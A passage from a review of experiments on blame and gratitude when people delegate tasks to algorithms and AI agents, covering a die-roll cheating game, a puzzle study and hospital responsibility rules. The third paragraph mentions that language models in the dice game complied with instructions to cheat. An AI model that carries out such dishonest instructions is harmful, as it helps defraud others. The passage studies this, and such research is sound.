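The same review contains some evidence that people reserve certain moral feelings for humans. In an experiment by Bauer and Gill, people saw it as a real act of kindness when a human overruled an algorithm's score in their favour. Gratitude for kindness is one of Strawson's reactive attitudes. A loan applicant may be pleased when a program approves her, but she will probably be grateful only to a banker who overrules the program's refusal.

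### From what people judge to what is right

Many of these participants were reading short stories about people they would never meet, and those who had money at stake rarely had much. In the dice game, a participant could earn at most 60 cents by cheating on every roll. Someone might fake a die roll for five cents but never defraud an insurer, or forgive a failed logic puzzle but not a missed vaccination. Irlenbusch thinks that laboratory experiments are good at identifying why people behave as they do, but that we often can't tell how well the results apply elsewhere. So it is reasonable to believe that vague instructions make cheating easier, but not to expect 85% of managers to cheat whenever they can set a goal.

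The machines have also changed. The program in the German experiment solved puzzles in 2019, when few people had ever given a task to an artificial agent. People who now use agents every day may expect a delegator to know how agents fail, and so be less forgiving of the delegator. The language models in the dice game, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence about current models. The findings about human delegators should hold for longer, since people's wish to avoid feeling dishonest doesn't depend on which model they use.

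Better experiments could fix all of these problems and still leave open whether people's judgments are right. Kneer and Loi's participants held people responsible for harm that machines did, but Matthias argued that nobody in such cases may have had enough control to deserve the blame. Danaher predicted that the public would look for culprits and might settle on a scapegoat, so if he were right, we would expect the public to always find someone to blame.

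People might also change their judgments on reflection. In the puzzle experiment, each participant judged delegations either to a machine or to a human, never both. *Hiding Behind Machines* therefore suggests that the leniency towards people who used a program was a subtle tendency, not a considered opinion. Many participants might have treated the two cases alike if they had seen them side by side.

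Common judgments still matter when writing rules about responsibility. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, people may see rules that clash with common intuitions as arbitrary or unfair, and then be less willing to follow them. If a hospital has a rule that excuses nurses for errors caused by a badly designed system, the experiments suggest that many patients would blame the nurse anyway. The hospital then has a good reason to explain the rule to patients, but their reaction is not a reason to blame the nurse.
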